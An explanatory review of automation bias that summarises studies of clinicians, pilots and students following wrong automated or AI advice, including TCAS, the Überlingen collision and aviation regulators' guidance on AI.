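Rarity may also make errors harder to notice. People searching images for a target tend to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare. According to *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026), Heudel and colleagues report that automation bias is particularly pronounced in ambiguous and low-prevalence cases. But a rare disease is different from a rare software error, and the life-support experiment found no clear difference between an aid that failed after five correct diagnoses and one that failed after 20. There is little direct evidence that people become worse at spotting wrong advice as it becomes less common.

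If people catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rarer, better software makes each check less effective. Suppose a system's error rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, and the chance that a six-minute check reveals an error that is present falls from 0.8 to 0.4 as a result. If correcting an error takes ten minutes, a check is then worthwhile only if it could avoid a loss of more than 3,010 minutes, compared with 1,510 if detection had stayed at 0.8. An expert who checks every recommendation would still miss fewer errors, about three per thousand instead of ten.

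### Learning from the outcome

People often become more confident after accepting wrong advice. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a pilot study from 2021, 50 general practitioners assessed skin lesions before and after seeing fictitious AI output. When the output was wrong, correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points and correct management plans by 29, but the doctors' confidence rose by 5.7 points. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a similar finding by Ong and colleagues, who had clinicians work on difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, the clinicians felt more confident and found the work easier, even in cases where their answer went from right to wrong. A doctor in this position feels no doubt that would prompt a second look, so the error is corrected only if something later reveals it.

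Seeing an aid fail once is sometimes enough to make people check it more carefully. Half of the students in the second life-support experiment met a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When the aid failed again at the end, two of these 44 followed it, compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen it fail. In the longest sessions, students who had seen the early failure opened 97.4% of the essential readings in the meantime, and the others opened 92.0%. The early failure sharply reduced students' stated trust in the aid, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they kept checking almost everything throughout.

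In that simulation, however, a wrong repair order left a red warning light on. Doctors seldom get such a clear signal, because patients can recover without the right treatment or stay ill despite it. Vinas and colleagues tested whether doctors would learn from such unclear evidence. Their two experiments had 223 participants, recruited online, who said they worked as doctors.

The physicians imagined treating a fictitious disease, Lyndsay syndrome, with a drug still under development. They saw 60 patients one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, because the chance of recovery was the same in both groups. At the end, they rated how effective the drug was for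 each group on a scale from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the recovery rate with the drug minus the recovery rate without it.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89.3% | 78.3% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients given the drug | 55.7% | 36.8% |
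| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

In both experiments, physicians gave the drug more often to the patients with the favourable label and rated it as more effective for them. In the second experiment, they also rated a useless drug as moderately effective or better.

By following the labels, the physicians produced evidence that seemed to confirm them. At the average treatment rates in the first experiment, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the others. A physician who only counted recoveries in each group would conclude that the AI was right, although the gap arose only because more patients in the first group got the drug. To find the mistake, the physician had to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients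 in the other. To judge the drug itself, the physician also had to compare treated patients with untreated ones, but an average physician in the first experiment left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

Vinas and colleagues suggest that several processes contribute. People believe the label by default and then use the drug mainly where they expect it to work, which is a form of confirmation bias. When treatment and recovery are both frequent, people also tend to see a causal link that does not exist. In the second experiment, physicians who gave the drug more often also rated it as more effective. In both experiments, the ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered, which is the rating someone might give if they ignored the untreated patients.

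The physicians' trust in the labels may have been partly reasonable. They knew nothing about the disease, and nobody told them whether the AI had passed any tests. Doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and Vinas and colleagues accept that their results cannot fully separate bias from sensible deference. The evidence against the labels was also fairly weak. In the first experiment, an average physician treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. With groups that small, chance alone would often make the two recovery rates differ by ten percentage points or more.

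The ratings of the useless drug are harder to defend. In the second experiment, the average physician left about 25 patients untreated and saw about 18 of them recover, which is strong evidence that patients got better without the drug.

The scenario was hypothetical, and the physicians had no patient histories, test results or colleagues to consult. The experiments also had no group without labels, so they cannot show how much the physicians would have overrated the drug without them. An earlier version with anonymous internet users produced the same pattern without explicitly attributing the labels to an AI, so people may respond this way to any official-looking classification.

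### How far attention explains these failures

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review proposes a model in which most of these failures are problems of attention. In the model, a person's readiness to rely on automation without enough checking depends on their attitudes and on properties of the system, such as its reliability. This readiness may lead them to pay less attention to the raw information, depending on the situation, including their workload from other tasks. The readiness grows if attention drops and nothing goes wrong, as in learned carelessness, and shrinks after a noticeable failure.

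The model fits the flight simulation well, since people missed failures only when other tasks competed for their attention. It also explains why incomplete checks and looking without seeing can lead to the same error, because in both cases the person has stopped paying attention to the evidence. The lasting effect of an early failure fits the second feedback loop. But trust recovered while checking stayed high, so people's readiness to rely on a system cannot be the same as their stated trust in it. Manzey co-wrote both the model and the life-support study, so the study is a less independent test of the model.

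Inattention does not explain the error of the student who saw the contradictory evidence, discounted it and followed the aid. Skitka's definition of a commission error includes such cases. They were rare in the life-support experiments but may be more common where the evidence is ambiguous and a person could reasonably think the machine is more likely to be right.

The physicians' mistakes are also difficult to explain by attention alone. They had no competing task, and each outcome appeared immediately after their decision. They could have noticed every recovery and still reached the wrong conclusion by comparing the wrong groups or leaving too few patients untreated. According to the model, their attitudes should matter, but in the first experiment neither their general views of AI nor their opinion of this system's reliability predicted how often they gave the drug. These attitudes were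 self-reported, however, and Vinas and colleagues suggest that attitudes people are unaware of may still have played a part.

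## What has aviation learned about pilots and automated advice?

An airline pilot can often check a warning in seconds, because a real fault shows up on several instruments at once. In the 1990s, Mosier, Skitka and their colleagues tested whether professionals look at the other instruments when doing so takes almost no effort. For *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits* (1998), they put 25 commercial pilots in a flight simulator. All of them flew "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens have replaced most of the dials.

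Some of the automation's failures came without a warning. For example, the system might load a new altitude incorrectly, and the pilot could discover this only by reading the display. The pilots missed about 55% of these failures.

The researchers also tested whether pilots would act on a false fire message. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the message appeared during a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, although they could have consulted five other fire indicators. In interviews, the same pilots said they would not shut down an engine because of such a message alone, and would only reduce its power to idle.

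Many of the pilots later remembered seeing other signs of fire that had not been there. The students in the life-support experiment who recalled a normal nitrogen flow made a similar mistake. Investigators therefore cannot rely on pilots' own accounts of whether they checked a warning, because pilots may sincerely remember a check that never happened.

The pilots may have had better reasons for shutting down the engine than the result suggests. An airliner can fly with one engine shut down, so a needless shutdown usually does less harm than leaving an engine burning. Airlines also use simulators to practise emergencies, so a fire message in a simulator is more likely to be part of the exercise than a display fault. But reducing the power to idle would have given the pilots time to check the other indicators, and they had said they would do this. The study was small, and each pilot met only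 one false fire, so it doesn't show how often pilots would make this mistake on real flights.

### Electronic checklists

NASA researchers had seen signs of the same problem in an earlier study of checklists. With a paper checklist, the crew reads out each item, looks at the relevant switch or instrument, and confirms its state. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) compared paper with two electronic versions in a simulator, using twelve crews from one major airline. One version required the crew to acknowledge each item by hand. The other detected which items were complete and marked them automatically.

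*Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) examined how crews in such a simulation decided whether to shut down an engine. Three quarters of the crews with the automatic checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with a quarter of those with a paper one. The crews with the automatic checklist also discussed less information before deciding. If these were the same twelve crews, divided equally, the difference was three crews out of four against one out of four, which chance alone could easily produce.

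Electronic checklists also prevent errors. Boorman (2001), in *Safety Benefits of Electronic Checklists*, analysed two decades of commercial accidents for Boeing, which makes aircraft with such checklists. He argues that they reduce or eliminate several errors that crews make with paper, such as skipping a line or a whole checklist. This is compatible with the 1992 result because a crew can complete every item on a list and still have misjudged which engine is damaged. To compare the two effects, researchers would have to count both kinds of error in one trial. Linskens, Reitsma and colleagues (2021), in *A Novel Automated Electronic Checklist for Non-Normal Event Resolution Tasks*, tested a more automated design with 12 commercial pilots but did not study automation bias.

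### Students with and without an automated aid

The false-fire trial had no comparison group of pilots without the automation. Skitka's group included such a comparison in an experiment with 80 undergraduates, half of whom had an automated aid. The students did what Skitka describes as a simplified version of flying an airliner. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when they passed certain points on a map, and responded when any of several gauges moved into a red zone. The joystick task was continuous and demanded the most attention.

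The eight trials, each a little more than eight minutes long, included 100 events in total. The aid announced events and told the student what to do, but it failed to announce six events and gave a wrong directive on another six. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always right. The table gives the average number of correct responses.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
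|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong directive | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Skitka does not report the figure of about 6, but it follows from her totals. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. (Skitka's discussion gives 65% accuracy on these events with the aid, but her average implies 59%.) Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong directives.

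The aid still improved the overall result by five events in a hundred. That advantage would have disappeared if the aid had been wrong about 20% of the time, assuming the students still responded to each kind of event at the same rates.

On average, the students thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%, and they underestimated the accuracy of its directives by a similar amount. Excessive faith in the aid's accuracy therefore does not explain their errors. Errors were more common among students who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and map, with a correlation of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. But the students answered these questions after the task, so some may have been explaining what they had just done.

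Students who had the aid were also no better at following the target with the joystick, and they found the experiment just as difficult. They seem to have looked at the gauges less but not shifted that attention to the joystick task.

### Does a second person help?

Airliners have two pilots, who could catch each other's mistakes. Skitka's group tested this with 144 students, 48 of whom worked alone and 96 in pairs. One member of each pair steered and pressed the buttons. The other helped watch for events while solving multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

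Across all conditions, omission errors (missing events that the aid had not announced) averaged 1.85 and commission errors (following its wrong directives) averaged 3.25, out of six opportunities for each. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report that pairs were as likely as people working alone to make either kind of error. This is striking because if two people each missed 31% of the unannounced events independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time.

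One explanation is that the two people's errors were not independent, because the same aid's silence or wrong directive could mislead both at once. Another is social loafing, in which people make less effort in a group than alone, perhaps because each expects someone else to be watching. Skitka cites an experiment in which groups of three made more than twice as many errors as individuals when watching for brief flashes on a screen.

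The pairs were students with a few minutes of practice, and the experimenters gave them no procedure for dividing the checks. Airline crews train together and have such procedures. A parallel NASA simulation used professional two-pilot crews, who also showed automation bias, but it included no pilots working alone, so it could not show whether a trained second pilot reduces the number of errors.

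The student experiment also compared three kinds of instruction. Students who were told they could verify the directives followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong directives. Those told they must verify them followed 3.31, and those who were also taught about omission and commission errors followed 2.59. Only this last group did significantly better than the others. Displaying the word "Verify" next to each directive made no difference, and neither the instructions nor the display reduced omission errors. Students who receive a directive know there is something to check, but they get no such cue when the aid misses an event.

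### Does accountability help?

Pilots know that they may have to explain their decisions to an employer or an investigator. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports two experiments on accountability, one with students and one with commercial pilots. In both, participants who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check that it was working correctly and made fewer errors.

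In the 1998 study, imposing accountability on some of the pilots had no significant effect on their performance. The researchers found the association only afterwards, when they compared pilots who reported a personal sense of accountability with those who did not. Pilots who are conscientious for other reasons might both feel more accountable and check more often, so the association does not show that an airline can reduce errors by telling pilots they are accountable.

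In a later experiment by Skitka's group, imposed accountability did reduce students' errors when they had to account for either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Students have little at stake in a simulated flight, so expecting an interview may make them try harder. Professional pilots already expect to answer for mistakes, so one more demand for justification may add little.

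### When there is no time to check

A collision warning may leave the crew less than half a minute to act. Most airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS, which works independently of air traffic control. It operates in the following steps:

1. About once a second, the TCAS unit sends a radio signal to the transponders of nearby aircraft. A transponder is a device that replies automatically with information such as the aircraft's altitude. The time the reply takes gives the distance.
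2. The unit estimates how long the aircraft will take to reach their closest point, mainly by dividing the distance by the closing speed. Two aircraft 10 nautical miles apart that are closing at 900 knots have 40 seconds.
3. If another aircraft becomes a possible threat, the crew hears a traffic advisory ("Traffic, traffic"), usually 20 to 48 seconds before the closest point. The pilots look for the other aircraft and prepare to respond, but do not manoeuvre yet.
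4. If the threat remains, a resolution advisory follows, usually 15 to 35 seconds before the closest point. It tells the pilot to climb, descend or limit the aircraft's vertical speed.
5. If both aircraft have TCAS, the units exchange messages so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other an instruction to descend.
6. The pilot should begin to respond within five seconds, usually by flying the manoeuvre by hand. The unit keeps recalculating, and can strengthen or reverse the instruction until it announces that the aircraft are clear of conflict.

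A typical first TCAS instruction is to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. A pilot who spent ten extra seconds checking it would lose about 250 feet of vertical separation. TCAS aims for a separation of between 300 and 700 feet, depending on altitude, so the check could use up most of the safety margin.

The check would also be unreliable. At night or in cloud, the crew may not see the other aircraft, and even in daylight it is hard to judge by eye whether a distant aircraft is higher or lower. The crew could ask the controller, but radar updates more slowly than TCAS, and the controller may not know what instructions the two crews have received.

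### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were on converging paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller responsible for both, in Zurich, was working alone at two workstations, and maintenance had disabled part of his warning system and the main telephone lines.

The controller noticed the conflict late, and 43 seconds before the collision he told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. The Tupolev's crew had already begun to descend, and a co-pilot pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb. The controller, who did not know about the TCAS instructions, then repeated his own more urgently. Both aircraft kept descending until they collided at just under 35,000 feet.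 All 71 people on board died, most of them children.

The Tupolev's crew made the opposite of a commission error, since they rejected a correct automated instruction in favour of a human one. But they had little reason to think they were wrong, because their flight manual described the controller's instructions as the most important protection against a collision, and TCAS as an additional aid. The German investigators concluded that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and that the system had come into use without a consistent plan for how it should work with air traffic control.

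The year before Überlingen, two Japanese airliners narrowly avoided a collision after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of a TCAS resolution advisory to climb. After Überlingen, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, made explicit that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with the controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller stops giving that aircraft instructions that would change its path.

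The rule makes sense even if TCAS is sometimes wrong, because the two units coordinate their instructions, and each instruction is safe only if the other crew does not do the same thing. If the crews used their own judgement, one might obey the system while the other obeyed the controller, as happened at Überlingen. A predictable response is therefore valuable in itself, which is seldom true of a doctor's response to a recommended drug.

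### Certification as a check made in advance

A pilot who obeys TCAS at once is not showing automation bias in the sense of skipping an adequate check. Engineers and regulators have done most of the checking before the system goes into service, when they have months for it. They simulate very large numbers of encounters between aircraft and compare what happens with and without the system:

risk ratio = risk of a near-collision with TCAS ÷ risk of a near-collision without it

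The ratio divides the risk with TCAS by the risk without it, so a ratio of 0.1 would mean that TCAS removes 90% of the risk. The calculation includes near-collisions that TCAS itself causes, for example when a manoeuvre turns a safe encounter into a dangerous one. Hospitals often have no measure of how their staff perform without their own software, so they lack the baseline needed for a similar comparison. Certification also spreads the work of verifying the system over every flight.

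The calculation depends on an assumption about how pilots will respond. If many hesitate or disobey, the real risk will be higher than the certified risk. At Überlingen, one crew did not follow its instruction, and TCAS did not reverse the other crew's instruction. Engineers later changed the software so that it reverses instructions more readily when both aircraft are climbing or both are descending.

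Certification can also fail because its assumptions about people are wrong. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a flight-control function could push the nose down repeatedly because of one faulty sensor. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise and counter this within seconds. In two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, the crews faced several alarms at once and did not regain control, and 346 people died. The function acted directly on the controls rather than advising the pilots, but assumptions about how quickly people respond matter just as much for advisory systems.

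### When the crew has time to check

Most cockpit advice is less urgent. A flight-planning tool may suggest a route around a storm, or a diagnostic system may identify a failed pump. The crew often has several minutes to decide and may have information the system lacks, such as what another crew just reported about the weather, so cross-checking the advice remains the crew's task.

Airlines divide this work between a pilot flying, who controls the aircraft's path, and a pilot monitoring, who watches the instruments, handles the radio and checks the other's actions. When one pilot enters a new route into the flight computer, the other compares it with the controller's clearance or the flight plan before they activate it. Before shutting down an engine, one pilot typically puts a hand on the control and names it, and the other confirms it is the right one.

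These procedures give each pilot something definite to compare, which the pairs of students did not have. But they are better at catching a hand on the wrong control than a false message. A pilot can confirm that a colleague is holding the control for the left engine without confirming that the left engine is on fire. If both pilots are relying on the same message, this confirmation adds no evidence of a fire. To catch a false message, at least one of them has to look at the other fire indicators.

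Experiments on slower decisions have found that extra time does not guarantee a thorough check. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) studied a tool for changing routes in flight and found that pilots with a more automated version spent less time thinking the decision through. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave experienced air traffic controllers a device that predicted conflicts several minutes ahead. When the device missed a conflict, considerably fewer controllers noticed it than when they worked without the device.

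### Regulators and AI advice

Machine-learning systems that give advice are harder to certify in the traditional way. For conventional flight software, engineers write down what the program must do and trace its code back to those requirements. A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from training data, so engineers can't trace each part of it to a written requirement. They can still test it extensively, but they have to show that the data and tests cover the conditions it will meet in service.

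The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI systems by how much authority they leave to people. In its 2024 guidance, Level 1 systems assist a person, for example by supporting a decision. Level 2 systems work in a team with a person and may carry out some decisions themselves under that person's oversight. Level 3 covers more independent automation. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on a first set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which cover Levels 1 and 2.

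Under EASA's guidance, developers should also decide when to show users an explanation, taking into account how urgent the situation is. An explanation that helps a crew with ten minutes to choose a route can distract a crew with ten seconds to avoid a collision. For urgent advice, an explanation may be more useful after the event, when investigators or engineers have time to study it.

In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) favours introducing AI gradually, starting where the risks are lower. It warns against describing AI systems as people, because this can obscure who is responsible for them. It also distinguishes "learned" systems, which stop changing before they enter service, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in use. Regulators can test a learned system in advance and approve that exact version, but a learning system could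 behave differently a month after approval, and a pilot with 20 seconds to respond would have no way of finding out.

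## How often do clinicians follow wrong advice, and does experience protect them?

Unlike pilots, who must obey TCAS instructions, doctors decide case by case whether to follow a computer's recommendation. In published studies, clinicians followed wrong recommendations at rates from about 6% to about 50%. Much of that range comes from differences in what researchers counted and what they divided it by.

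The lowest rates date from before modern AI. The systematic review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt put negative consultations, in which clinicians give up a correct decision for wrong advice, at between 6% and 11%. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* describes a typical result, in which clinicians using a computerised diagnostic system did this in 6% of cases. Rosbach and colleagues point out that the studies in the review mostly asked clinicians to choose between distinct options and seldom involved images. The studies also did not examine how individual differences affected the result, so they cannot show whether experience helps. Rosbach and colleagues also cite a pooled estimate that wrong advice makes an incorrect judgement 26% more likely. This is a relative increase, so doctors who would have been wrong in 30% of cases would be wrong in about 38%.

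*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, describes a study of heart tracings in which software had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10%, patients received unnecessary drugs to control their heart rhythm or thin their blood. This study comes closer than a negative consultation rate to measuring how often clinicians follow wrong advice.

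In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) found a higher rate of following wrong advice in a test with planted errors. They showed 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 short fictional cases each, with recommendations drafted by GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. In every set, 11 of the 21 recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the right ones.

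After each case, participants learned whether the recommendation had been right and gained or lost points accordingly, so they could have worked out that the system was wrong more than half the time. They trusted the wrong recommendations less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but still often accepted them. The participants came from a paid online panel that did not give the researchers proof of their qualifications. Most were nurses, and the task did not test whether they could have made the diagnoses themselves.

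### Wrong advice compared with right advice

Some of the largest losses of accuracy come from mammography. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists were given suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

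| Radiologists | Correct ratings with right suggestions | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists read every mammogram with a suggestion, so the middle column is not an unaided baseline. The drops of 60, 57 and 37 percentage points combine the harm from wrong suggestions with the loss of help from right ones.

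Much of the drop among inexperienced readers must still come from wrong suggestions making them less accurate than they would have been alone. Someone choosing at random among five categories would be right about 20% of the time, and even a new radiologist should do much better than that without help. The result for very experienced readers is harder to interpret. If they would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly without help, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 15 points and right ones raised it by about 22. A rating can also be wrong by only one category, which does not always change the patient's care.

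Another mammography experiment tested omission errors. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that when the AI missed a cancer, the median share of cancers that radiologists found fell from 71% to 39%. Eye-tracking showed that they fixated less on these cases and for a shorter time. They seem to have searched less, whereas many of the students who missed the wrong diagnosis in the life-support experiment had opened all the readings they needed.

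Qazi and colleagues tested advice from a language model in a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (preprint 2025, published in *NEJM AI* 2026). The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as their usual sources. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. The other half received recommendations with errors that the researchers had planted in three of the six cases.

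| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The averages cover all six cases, but only three had errors. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the unadjusted gap of 14.4 points in top diagnoses would be about 29 points on the three with errors, and the misled group would have been right about 62% of the time on those. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted GPT-4o, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the advice was probably larger.

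As in the mammography experiment, the study compared wrong advice with right advice and had no group without AI advice. It therefore can't show how much of the 29-point gap was harm from the wrong advice and how much was help that the group given wrong advice did not get. If physicians working alone would have diagnosed 75% of the three altered cases correctly, about 13 points were harm and about 16 were missed help. If they would have diagnosed only 62% correctly, the wrong advice did no harm on average and merely failed to help.

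The physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, while participants in Goddard's pilot took 60 to 90 seconds, so lack of time does not obviously explain the physicians' errors.

The physician Brian Hudes describes another study, in which the AI's advice was deliberately dangerous, in an opinion article (Hudes, in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*). The study, a 2026 preprint without peer review, gave 225 physicians written cases from neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar conditions. Physicians made a harmful decision 49.4% of the time when the researchers had steered the advice towards a harmful choice, and 2.0% of the time when they had not. Only two of the 225 detected the manipulation. These results are a better guide to what sabotage could do than to the effect of ordinary errors, which are not designed to mislead.

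### Would any wrong information do the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the effect in Qazi's trial resembles the effect of any wrong information. A doctor who reads a wrong diagnosis in a referral letter may also settle on it, and nobody would call that automation bias. To test the objection directly, researchers would have to give one group a wrong diagnosis from an AI, a second group the same diagnosis from a colleague, and a third group no suggestion. Qazi's trial had only AI advice, so it cannot show that the source mattered.

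Indirect evidence is mixed. An earlier version of the experiment by Vinas and colleagues supports the objection, because people followed meaningless labels even though nothing explicitly attributed them to an AI. Rosbach and colleagues cite two measurements of the weight of advice that count against it. People typically move about 30% of the way towards outside advice, whereas general practitioners assessing cancer risk moved about 54% of the way towards an AI's estimate. But the two figures come from different people doing different tasks. The doctors may also have had good reason to give the AI more weight, because moving halfway is sensible when the advice is independent and about as good as one's own judgement.

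The objection therefore limits what the trial can prove about AI. It matters less to the patient, who receives the wrong treatment whatever the source of the error, but it would matter to a hospital choosing a remedy. If doctors accept wrong diagnoses from any source, the hospital should teach them to question all diagnoses, because a warning about AI would address only part of the problem.

AI advice may still differ from a colleague's in ways that affect how easily clinicians miss an error. Choudhury et al. note that clinicians commonly trust but verify their colleagues' advice, and that AI systems do not share accountability with them as colleagues do. A faulty system can also give the same wrong advice to every doctor who uses it.

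### Finding an error in a longer answer

In most of these experiments, clinicians judged one recommendation, but an AI answer in prose may contain many statements, only one of which is false. In a study of junior clinicians published in *npj Digital Medicine* in September 2026, participants found 15.8% of the hallucinations in medical information from GPT-4o. Ashoo adds that 13% of the participants found none.

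Trainee doctors seem to have done better in *Integrating AI into clinical education* (2025), in which 142 general practice trainees identified hallucinations from the same model with 55.0% accuracy. The researchers distinguished wrong answers with explanations that contradict the facts, wrong answers with correct explanations, and correct answers with flawed explanations. In the last case, a doctor could give the right treatment without noticing the flaw.

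*Integrating AI into clinical education* reports an accuracy of 55.0%, which may not be comparable with a detection rate of 15.8%. An accuracy score usually gives credit for recognising sound statements as well as false ones. If half the items are false, someone who guesses would score 50% on average, and someone who calls every item sound would score 50% without detecting any errors.

Neither result measures the rate of automation bias. A clinician may miss a false statement because they trust the AI, or because they do not know the fact and would have been wrong without the AI too. To separate the two, researchers could ask similar clinicians the same factual questions without showing them an AI answer.

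### Anchoring and time pressure

Rosbach and colleagues found a negative consultation rate of about 7% among pathology experts, which looks low beside these results partly because of how they counted. Each of the 28 experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because direct DNA sequencing requires at least 25% tumour cells. Moving from a correct 60% to 85% because of the AI would therefore not count as a negative consultation, although moving from 26% to 24% could.

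The researchers used a working AI model and added no errors to its output. The model was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The experts' estimates were still more accurate overall with its help.

Half of the images had a time limit. Negative consultations were no more frequent with the limit, but when they occurred, the estimates were further from the truth. There were only about 39 negative consultations (7% of 560 estimates), so the study could easily have missed a moderate change in their frequency.

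To measure anchoring, Rosbach and colleagues fitted this equation, leaving aside a term for differences between individuals:

estimate with AI = a + b × own first estimate + c × AI estimate

The value of c measures how strongly the final estimate follows the AI's estimate when the expert's first estimate is held constant. The AI's estimate had almost as much influence as the expert's own first estimate. The AI's influence grew under time pressure, but the expert's first estimate still had slightly more.

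Some of c would probably appear even if the experts had never seen the AI's estimate. An expert who looks at the same image two weeks later bases the new estimate on what the image shows, and so does the AI, so the two will tend to agree even without the advice. Time pressure may also make first estimates less reliable, which would lower b and raise c without any additional anchoring. A second unaided session would have shown how much of the shift was due to the advice.

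Other research on time pressure is inconsistent. Rosbach and colleagues cite one experiment in which people relied more on automation when time was short and another in which they relied less. A hurried doctor may accept the advice to save effort or ignore it because reading it takes time.

### Why the results diverge

Küper and colleagues (2025) found that dermatologists relied little on AI advice. Clinicians can be reluctant to use one system and easily misled by another, so this finding need not contradict the mammography results. The table shows how much the studies differ in what they measured.

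| Task | Source of wrong advice | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating tumour cells | Natural errors of an AI model | 7% of all estimates went from right to wrong | Own estimate two weeks earlier |
| Short cases, mostly nurses | Planted in 11 of 21 cases | 50% of wrong recommendations accepted | 84% of right ones accepted |
| Mammograms, very experienced readers | Planted in 12 of 40 cases | 54.5% of ratings wrong | 17.7% wrong with right suggestions |
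| Six written cases, GPT-4o | Planted in three of six cases | 23.9% of top diagnoses wrong across all six | 9.5% wrong with unaltered advice |
| Neurocritical care | Steered towards harm | 49.4% of targeted decisions harmful | 2.0% harmful with aligned advice |

The 7% and the 50% could even describe people who treat advice similarly. The 7% excludes everyone whose own estimate was already wrong, and its denominator includes cases where the advice was right as well as cases where it was wrong.

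The timing of the advice may also matter. The pathologists and Goddard's doctors had committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas the radiologists in the mammography experiment had a suggestion from the start of each reading, so it could affect what they looked for. This explanation is a guess, because no one has compared the two arrangements across these tasks.

Errors also differ in how easy they are to notice. Any doctor may spot a dose ten times too large, while a plausible but wrong diagnosis may take several tests to rule out. Researchers choose which errors to plant to suit the purpose of their study. A study with subtle errors will find more automation bias than one with absurd errors, even if the participants are equally careful, so it is unwise to average the rates in the table.

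### Experience

Experience seems to reduce the influence of wrong advice. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists rated more than twice as many mammograms correctly as inexperienced ones. Dratsch and colleagues also scored how strongly readers followed suggestions that were too high, and the average was 4.0 for inexperienced readers, 2.4 for moderately experienced ones and 1.2 for very experienced ones. The very experienced readers were also slightly more accurate than the others when the suggestion was right, so they did not lose the benefit of correct advice by resisting wrong advice.

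But they still gave the wrong rating to more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. There was no baseline for their ratings without AI, so it is unclear how many of those mistakes they would have made anyway.

In the pathology study, experts relied less on the AI if they were more experienced or more confident in their unaided estimates. Relying less on the AI helps only when it is wrong. Greater confidence in their AI-assisted estimates was associated with greater reliance, perhaps because agreement with the AI reassured them. A doctor's confidence is therefore a poor sign that they will resist wrong advice, unless it is confidence in a judgement they made without the AI.

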